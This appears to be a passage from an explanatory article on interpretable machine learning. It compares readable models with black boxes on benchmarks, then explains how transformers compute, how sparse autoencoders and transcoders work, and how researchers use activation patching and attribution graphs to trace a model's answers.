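Complicated models are also easier to use incorrectly. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

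The argument about imitation is strong, but it doesn't apply to explanations made by rerunning the black box itself with a changed input, such as one fewer debt. Rudin objects that these explanations are too narrow, because the smallest change that matters may differ from person to person. She concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy.

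### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The usual objection to her view is that they may be, and that some people would then get wrong decisions. When features are meaningful, she writes, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

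Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested this with seven additive models and seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs they found "no strict trade-off", but additive models may still perform worse on particular datasets. Koike's figures show where this happens. XGBoost, the black box in this comparison, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Lower errors are better.

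| Prediction task | Linear model | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |

For house prices, the EBM with pairs is no less accurate than XGBoost. For bicycle rentals, adding pairs halves the EBM's error, probably because the features interact strongly, but XGBoost's error is still 18% lower. Its trees can also combine three or more features, which pair functions can't. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that additive models are less accurate where such higher-order interactions dominate. On Koike's largest dataset, with health data from about 70,000 people, even logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, did slightly better than XGBoost.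 But Koike ran XGBoost with its default settings, and tuning might have improved it.

TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, includes tuned models and ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabArena* (2025) reports that, in the first results, the best linear entry had 919 points and the best entry for LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, had 1,532. That gap means LightGBM should beat the linear entry on about 97% of datasets. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error about 31% lower than the linear entry's but only 8% lower than LightGBM's.

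Additive models come closer to the performance of black boxes. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied the official ratings for 36 smaller datasets in June 2026. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model, had 1,272 points. That was more than a random forest (1,171) but about 160 fewer than LightGBM, both of which are black boxes made of trees. With that lead, LightGBM should outperform the EBM on about seven datasets in ten.

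The best black boxes have improved a lot since Rudin wrote. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models led TabArena by November 2026. Developers train such a model once, usually on millions of artificial tables or more, and it then predicts new cases without further training. A lender would give it the new application along with past customers' records and outcomes. Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, has 213 million parameters, and its prediction for one applicant depends on the other customers' records, so the applicant has no formula to read. Competition is moving fast. The model that Cheng, Gao and colleagues presented a few weeks earlier in *TabAbax* (2026) had 1,676 points but ranked only 11th of 99.

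Ratings reflect how often a model wins, so they can make small differences look large. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* compared 13 models on 19 datasets. Logistic regression was rated at 554 points and the leading foundation model at 1,503. But on small tables of numbers, logistic regression scored 91.2% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, while the best model scored 93.7%.

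Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability don't *necessarily* conflict is therefore supported, but her broader claim that simple models usually do about as well looks too optimistic for linear models. EBMs lose much less accuracy, and sometimes none. Benchmarks may also understate the value of readable models, because they fix the data in advance. In New York, Rudin found that reading a model helped people notice and correct errors in the data, a benefit that benchmarks can't measure.

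Choosing among readable models also takes testing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs came first at predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no outcomes the other methods had no stable order, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one. A lender would have to try several on its own records, ideally alongside a black box. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model does equally well.

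### When there is too much to read

A model from a readable family can still be too large to read. With Koike's settings, the EBM for bicycle rentals has 13 curves and up to 65 pair functions, so a person would have to study up to 78 plots, some with irregular shapes that are hard to interpret. Koike's own model has only 15 simple components, but its error is 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the EBM. Trees grow even faster, since every extra level can double the number of end points. Because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes, Billa and colleagues allowed at most six levels, or up to 64 end points.

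Correlated features can make even small models hard to interpret. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. This is probably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, so without those features vaccination partly indicates vulnerability. Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, but this was because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Reading a model can reveal such a pattern, but a doctor has to recognise that using it to decide who needs treatment first would be dangerous.

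### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the lender adds a fourth input, late fee, which is 1 if it ever charged the applicant one. In its past records, it charged everyone who missed a payment and nobody else. The last term of the loan model could then take any of these forms:

| Last term | Refused applicant's score | Her score if the lender had waived the fee |
|---|---|---|
| −4 × income × missed payment | 48 | 48 |
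| −4 × income × late fee | 48 | 60 |
| −2 × income × missed payment − 2 × income × late fee | 48 | 54 |

All three versions give every past customer the same score, so testing them on those records can't show which is best. An auditor who reads the first version will conclude that late fees don't matter, and one who reads the second will conclude that missed payments don't. If the applicant's late fee were waived, she would get the loan under the second and third versions but not under the first.

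Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The models need only be similarly accurate, as in Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with the rule list above. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the rule list uses only age, prior offences and sex. Prior offences appear in two of the rule list's three rules for predicting arrest, but according to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't seem to depend heavily on criminal history. How much a criminal record matters therefore depends on which model someone reads. The comparison covers only one county, and COMPAS is secret, so researchers have had to infer what it depends on. Still, anyone claiming that a factor is important for predicting arrests in general, and not just in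 one model, should check whether other similarly accurate models also rely on it.

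## What are the parts of a language model, and how do they pass information?

Large language models consist of formulas too. Almost all are transformers, a type of neural network. Tull and colleagues show how to draw a transformer, like a decision tree, as a diagram of connected parts. The transformer's parts usually have no obvious meaning, unlike the tree's questions, so researchers have to work out what each one does.

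### The vector that every layer adds to

Suppose the lender's language model is writing the refusal letter and the text so far is "Your income is too". Assume each word is one token. The model has to produce the next token.

The small transformer that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, has 67 million parameters. It would turn this prompt into four vectors, one per token, each with 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through four blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Larger models have the same structure with more and wider blocks.

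No layer replaces the vectors. Each one reads them, calculates new vectors of the same length and adds these on. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. For one block, the two steps are:

x_i ← x_i + Σ_h h(x)_i

x_i ← x_i + m(x_i)

Here x_i is the vector at position i and x stands for the vectors at all positions. Attention head h adds h(x)_i at position i, and the feed-forward layer adds m(x_i) there.

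Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it by adding its negative. The researchers found hints that some components delete information this way.

### How information moves between positions

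Before the first attention layer, the vector for "too" contains nothing about income. Only attention heads can bring that information over from another position. Each attention layer in the small model has six heads, and each head works in three steps:

v_j = W_V x_j

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

h(x)_i = W_O r_i

W_V and W_O are tables of parameters. The first extracts a shorter vector v_j from each position j, with 128 numbers in the small model. The head then mixes these vectors according to the attention weights A_ij, which give the share that position i takes from position j. W_O turns the mixture r_i back into 768 numbers. The attention weights come from two more parameter tables, W_Q and W_K:

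A_ij = e^(q_i · k_j) / Σ_n e^(q_i · k_n), where q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j

The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Models usually also divide the total by a constant. The sum over n covers position i and all earlier positions, so the weights for each position add up to 1. Information can therefore pass from "income" to "too", but not the other way.

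As Elhage and colleagues point out, W_Q and W_K determine where a head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it takes and how it adds the result. This helps explain why a large attention weight is weak evidence that a word mattered. If a head gives "income" a weight of 0.9 but W_O turns the result into a vector close to zero, the head changes almost nothing.

The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, has this basic form:

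m(x_i) = W_out σ(W_in x_i)

W_in produces one number for each neuron, and the small model has 3,072 neurons per layer. The function σ keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, a column of W_out, scaled by the resulting number. A neuron therefore works a bit like the rule "if the vector matches this pattern, add that vector". In the example, one neuron might respond to a combination of "income" and "too" by adding a vector that makes "low" more likely.

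Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of most of their analysis because they had much less success understanding them, and called this a major weakness. Their clearest results concern models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

### From the last vector to a printed word

After the final block, the model needs only the vector at the last position, x_last, to predict the next token. It compares this vector with a vector u_w for every token w in the vocabulary:

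z_w = u_w · x_last

The result z_w is the token's logit. The small model calculates 50,277 of them, one for each token it could write next. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_w = e^(z_w / T) / Σ_v e^(z_v / T)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. Finally, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

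Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits of 4, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, each token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of those powers for all three tokens. Here e⁴ is about 54.6, e³ about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, which add up to 77.4. The probability of "low", which has the logit of 4, is then 54.6 / 77.4, or 70.5%.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
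|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| small | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| high | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

A lower temperature makes the most likely token more likely to be picked. Always picking the token with the highest logit works like using a temperature very close to zero.

If the letter says "small" at a temperature of 1, the model's components explain only why that word had a probability of 25.9%, and a random draw then selected it. The temperature and the draw are part of the system around the model, so a record of the prompt and the parameters isn't enough to reproduce the letter.

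### Dividing a logit among the components

The last vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers added at that position. Its logits are therefore sums too:

z_w = u_w · e + Σ_h u_w · h + Σ_m u_w · m

Here e is the token vector for "too", h runs over what each attention head added at that position, and m over what each feed-forward layer added. Researchers call this division direct logit attribution. With invented numbers, it could look like this for the letter:

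| Component | Contribution to "low" | Contribution to "small" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector for "too" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heads that copy from "income" | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| All other heads | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Logit** | **4.0** | **3.0** | **1.0** |

Elhage and colleagues call the first row the direct path, which runs from the token vector straight to the output. It mostly reflects which tokens often follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

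The heads that copy from "income" contribute most to the logit of "low", but they raise "small" almost as much. The feed-forward layers raise "low" the most relative to "small". This relative effect is usually more informative, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An analyst who asks why the model favoured "low" therefore has to specify which other token to compare it with.

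Direct logit attribution leaves out effects that pass through later layers. For example, the feed-forward layers might raise the logit for "low" only because the heads had already copied information about income to the last position. If the feed-forward layers would contribute 0.2 instead of 1.5 without those heads, removing the heads would lower the logit by 3.1, although the table lists only 1.8 for them. The method also assigns no separate contribution to anything a layer calculated at the position of "income", because that information can reach the output only through a head.

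The formulas so far have also omitted normalisation. Most models rescale the vector before each layer and again before calculating the logits. A common version divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared numbers, which keeps its length roughly constant. Suppose one component adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4). The sum (3, 4) has a length of 5, and dividing by that length turns the first component's 3 into 0.6. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the result 1, so the first component's contribution changes even though its output is the same. Analysts usually keep the scale at the value it had for the actual prompt. The contributions then add up to the logit, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing a component.

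### Why single neurons are poor units of description

An analyst can divide a logit further, into contributions from single neurons, but the result may still be hard to understand because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A reader learns little from "Neuron 1,204 contributed 0.3" if that neuron responds to incomes, tennis scores and French verbs.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a model gives features overlapping directions so that its vectors can represent more features than they have dimensions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls this a hypothesised cause. For example, a vector with two numbers might have to represent three features: income, debts and missed payments. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, pointing 120 degrees away from the other two. If only income is active, comparing the vector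 with the three arrows gives 1 for income and −0.5 for each of the others. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then gives the correct values, 1 for income and 0 for the others. If income and debts are both active, the comparison gives only 0.5 for each instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

This is useful in transformers because so many components share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

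### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to take such overlapping vectors apart. It works on a vector x from inside the language model, whose own parameters stay fixed:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line converts x into a much longer list z, in which almost every number is zero. Each position in the list is an internal feature, and f is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. The second line rebuilds the vector, as x̂, from the features that remain. W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are the SAE's own parameters, and training adjusts them to minimise:

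‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ times each active feature's value to the loss. If λ is 0.1, a feature with a value of 2 adds 0.2, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 0.2. The penalty also pushes values below those that would minimize the reconstruction error, so many newer SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero.

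*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 73,728 features for Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. That is 32 times the length of the vector, and between 80 and 320 features are active at a time. To work out what a feature stands for, people or another language model read the texts that activate it most and write a label. In Rizzo and co-authors' terms, the label is an interpretation and may be false.

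An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates the calculation a feed-forward layer performs. It receives the layer's input x and learns to produce a prediction ŷ of the layer's output y, again with few active features, by minimising ‖y − ŷ‖². According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, transcoders make it easier to trace how features affect each other, because the direct connections between transcoder features become linear once the attention weights are held fixed. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

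### How much of the model do these features recover?

Researchers often report the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here ȳ is the average of the vectors that the features should reproduce. A perfect reconstruction scores 0%, while always predicting the average scores 100%.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers and about eight billion parameters. Their best version used 360 active features per token and left 27.1% of the variance unexplained on average. The most common older design left 32.2% unexplained, even with 452 active features. When every layer had the same number of active features, the middle of the model was hardest to reconstruct, with more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Setting only a total number of active features for all layers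 to share reduced the unexplained variance in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

A small reconstruction error can still damage the model's answers if it affects something important, so researchers also replace parts of the model with the reconstruction and measure how well the model then predicts text. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as it would have after 10% of its training, a recovery of 10%. Models improve slowly late in training, so a low recovery can reflect a small rise in prediction error. In Bushnaq and colleagues' own small model, a rise from 2.71 to 2.99 counts as a recovery of 9.4%. Still, a 10% recovery after replacing a single layer is a poor result for a method meant to capture what that layer represents.

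A large reconstruction error, on the other hand, may do little harm. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests transcoders against a method that keeps the layer's own neurons but sets all except the most active to zero. After a simple trained correction, this method matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, despite a much higher reconstruction error. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the model writes.

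### Are these the model's own features?

A transcoder is a second model that imitates part of the language model, so Rudin's objection to imitations also applies to it. Similar outputs don't show that the transcoder and the part it imitates work the same way.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from known features. Each vector of 100 numbers combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features, and they trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none. SAEs can therefore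 find the true features under favourable conditions, but you can't tell whether they have from the variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction.

They then compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The constrained versions scored almost as well. For example, they scored 0.87 on how well a language model's labels predicted when a feature was active, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of whether changing features changes specific facts in the output, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

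This comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning when there are thousands of dimensions to turn in. Versions with completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against them.

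*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that criticism. It audited six tests from the most widely used collection. On two, scores could fall as training went on, which would suggest that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable one was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Claims that a new design is slightly better therefore need support from several training runs.

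The features a transcoder learns can also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only some 22,000 had a close match in the other one. Roughly half of those were near copies of single neurons already in the model. An analyst could therefore explain an answer using features that wouldn't appear in a second training run.

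They also compared how small changes in input affect the output of a layer and of its transcoder. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3 in the layer they examined most closely. The features resembling single neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the rest scored only about 0.05. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already argued that the model's own feed-forward layers are almost as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

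Neurons alone are still not enough. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 specific two-word phrases, transcoders had a feature that responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. For the colour red, the model used three neurons that also responded to other things, while the transcoder combined neurons into a feature more specific to red. Copies of neurons are also rare in early layers, and the main results cover only single-layer transcoders. For now, neurons seem a good starting point in later layers, and transcoders seem more useful for narrow concepts.

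Researchers disagree on what to do next. Google DeepMind offers SAEs for every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, but its research team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental work on such tools a lower priority. Zhuo and colleagues are trying to improve transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, divide up the model's parameters instead of its vectors. They object that SAEs and transcoders use different formulas from the original network, which makes it hard to say which parameters did what.

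Their method splits each parameter table into simple pieces that add up to the original, and looks for the few pieces needed for each input. In the small model, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use were needed per token. Keeping only the needed pieces recovered between 8% and 12% of the training, depending on how strictly they defined "needed". That is similar to the GPT-4 figure, but it covers the whole network except the tables for input and output tokens. But the pieces marked as unnecessary aren't always safe to remove. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to switch them off, a short search found one that did limited damage, while a 160-step search found one that made the output very different from the original model's.

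## How do researchers find which parts work together on an answer?

Researchers intervene on a model to find out which features an answer depended on and how those features affected each other, because knowing which features are active on a prompt isn't enough to tell. They change a value inside the model, run it again and compare the outputs. Usually they look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task.

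### Activation patching

The basic experiment copies an internal value from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a first input and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a second input that differs only in the respect under study, and record the output.
3. Run the second input again, but overwrite one internal value with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the output for the first input.

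share restored = (patched output − second output) / (first output − second output)

The product of income and missed payment, an internal value in the loan model, shows how this works. For the refused applicant, the product is 3 and the score is 48. For an applicant who differs only in having no missed payment, the product is 0 and the score is 60. Copying the 0 into the refused applicant's run raises her score to 60, so the share restored is 100%, and the whole effect of the missed payment must pass through that product. Copying the debts term changes nothing because it is −10 in both runs, so this pair of applicants can't show how much debts matter.

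With a language model, researchers usually measure the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary", the indirect object, to "John". For comparison, the researchers used sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

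Wang and colleagues traced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" to 26 of its 144 attention heads. In outline, some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has already occurred. Other heads pass this information to the last position, where it reduces the attention that a third group, called name movers, gives to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To find which heads supply information to which others, they also patched single connections, overwriting only what one head receives from another.

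When researchers switched off the name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" barely fell, because other heads that normally did little copied the name instead. An analyst who tests components one at a time may therefore overlook one that is responsible for an answer, because removing it makes almost no difference.

### Estimating patches and automating the search

Every patch requires another run of the model. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs, and that is for one pair of prompts on a very small model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate:

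effect ≈ (a₁ − a₂) × s

Here a₁ is the saved value, a₂ is the value in the second run, and s is the slope, meaning how fast the output changes when that value changes slightly. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust parameters, produces the slopes for all internal values at once. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass can therefore replace thousands of patches.

For the product in the loan model, the estimate is (0 − 3) × (−4) = 12 points, which is exactly right because the score is a straight line in that product. But interactions cause errors. Suppose the comparison applicant has a clean record and earns 5,000 euros a month, so her score is 80. Starting from the refused applicant, the slope is 6 for income and −12 for the missed payment. The estimates are 2 × 6 = 12 and −1 × −12 = 12, which add up to 24 points, but the real difference is 32. The missing 8 points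 come from the interaction. Such errors can be much larger in a language model, which has many layers of curved functions, so it makes sense to confirm the most important estimates with real patches.

Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for the circuit. Their algorithm starts at the output and works back through the connections between components. It replaces the value passing along each connection with the value from the other prompt. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so the circuit's size depends partly on the threshold the analyst chooses.

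An automated search of this kind finds the components that matter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the search does not show what each one does. Researchers still have to work out, for example, what head 9 in layer 9 does. The paper's own method, the attribution graph, therefore starts from components that people can label.

### Building a replacement model

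Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

Researchers build a "replacement model" by replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Run on its own, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were too easy for it. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

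To explain a single output, researchers need something closer to the original model, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation values fixed at those from the original's run. At every layer and position, it also adds back the transcoder's reconstruction error as an error term, so its output matches the original's exactly. The error terms would guarantee this match even for a badly trained transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. However, researchers can use the error terms to see how much of an answer depends on things the features failed to capture.

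The cross-layer design can also hide steps that the original model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary single-layer transcoders show a path of seven steps made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out part of the computation if the original model really does amplify the idea of Copenhagen step by step, alternating it with Denmark.

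### From features to a graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on a later one. For an edge from feature s to node t, it is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is how active the source feature is and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. To obtain w, the software adds up every route from one feature to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads. Because the attention weights and normalisation values are fixed, these effects simply add up, and the total input to a feature is

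h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

The feature becomes active if h_t is above its threshold. With invented numbers, the input to a feature that makes the model more likely to write "Austin" might look like this:

| Source | Activity | Strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 |
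| **Total input** | | | **4.0** |

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It first converts the edges into each node into shares, ignoring minus signs. In the table, "Texas" supplies 50% of the input. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies 40% of the input to the output token, the path from "Texas" through it has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths, however long. If N is the table of all shares, the influences are

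B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The software keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Pruning a graph removes some information along with the clutter. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

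Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features by hand. In a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features respond to that word in different spellings and contexts. All three matter only because the word starts with D, so the researchers treat them as one. They tried several automatic grouping methods and found none good enough.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label features. The results are promising but cover only one model and 15 reference graphs. The method also does not use each feature's layer and position or the influence of features on each other, which a human analyst would look at first.

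### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach the same answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

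On one path in the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. On another, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which raise the chance that the next word will be a capital city. The two paths meet in "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so the two-step route works alongside a shortcut.

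The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting "say a capital" led it to name things that weren't capitals.

The researchers also did an experiment very similar to activation patching. They took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, put them into the run about Dallas and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state helps determine the answer. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, this swap should not have changed its answer to the capital of California.

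The evidence is weaker on how much each route contributes in normal use. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their original value, beyond the range they would normally reach. Swapping in a place that isn't an American state sometimes required an even larger change. The method also guarantees some of the confirmations. When attention is fixed and one feature feeds directly into another, inhibiting the first has to weaken the second, because the graph and the experiment both rely on the same calculation. The experiment mainly tests the graph through its effects on later steps and, above all, on the answer.

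Ameisen and colleagues checked this more broadly on 20 prompts for the 18-layer model. They removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also compared how the original model and the local replacement model respond to a change. The responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Long chains of features in a graph therefore deserve less confidence than neighbouring steps.

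### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test because researchers can run a feature on every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and record exactly when it is active. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main routes working in parallel:

- A rough route combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is about 92".
- A precise route combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5".

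Together they single out 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The middle step of the precise route resembles a line in an addition table. The model needs this step because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no others. Its total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 combined is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combined, because the same four numbers go in. If it is active for both correct pairs, it must also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs, such as 6 and 9.

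Inhibiting the feature for the final 6 weakened the precise route and left the rough one mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which is what it would get if it added 9 and 9 in the ones place while keeping the total the right size. By the same logic, inhibiting the feature for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the first result may fit this explanation partly by luck.

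The same features are also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. In one example, the model predicts the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the "6 plus 9" feature is active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model wrote 1998.

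Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. Its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for the answer contained the same rough and precise routes as before, but not this method. The researchers attribute the difference to training. The model learned to add because that helped it predict numbers, but it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, so the two skills may be unrelated.

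Other researchers, studying neurons instead of transcoder features, had already found similar combinations of rough and exact rules in language models, and the results of the inhibition experiments mostly match the graph. But labeling the features correctly took work. Ameisen and colleagues admit that, going only by example texts, they first thought the "6 plus 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". They noticed the mistake because they could check every possible sum, whereas nobody can check every possible text about refusals or medical symptoms.

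### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published examples are the successes, and even for these, the graphs cover only a small part of what the model did.

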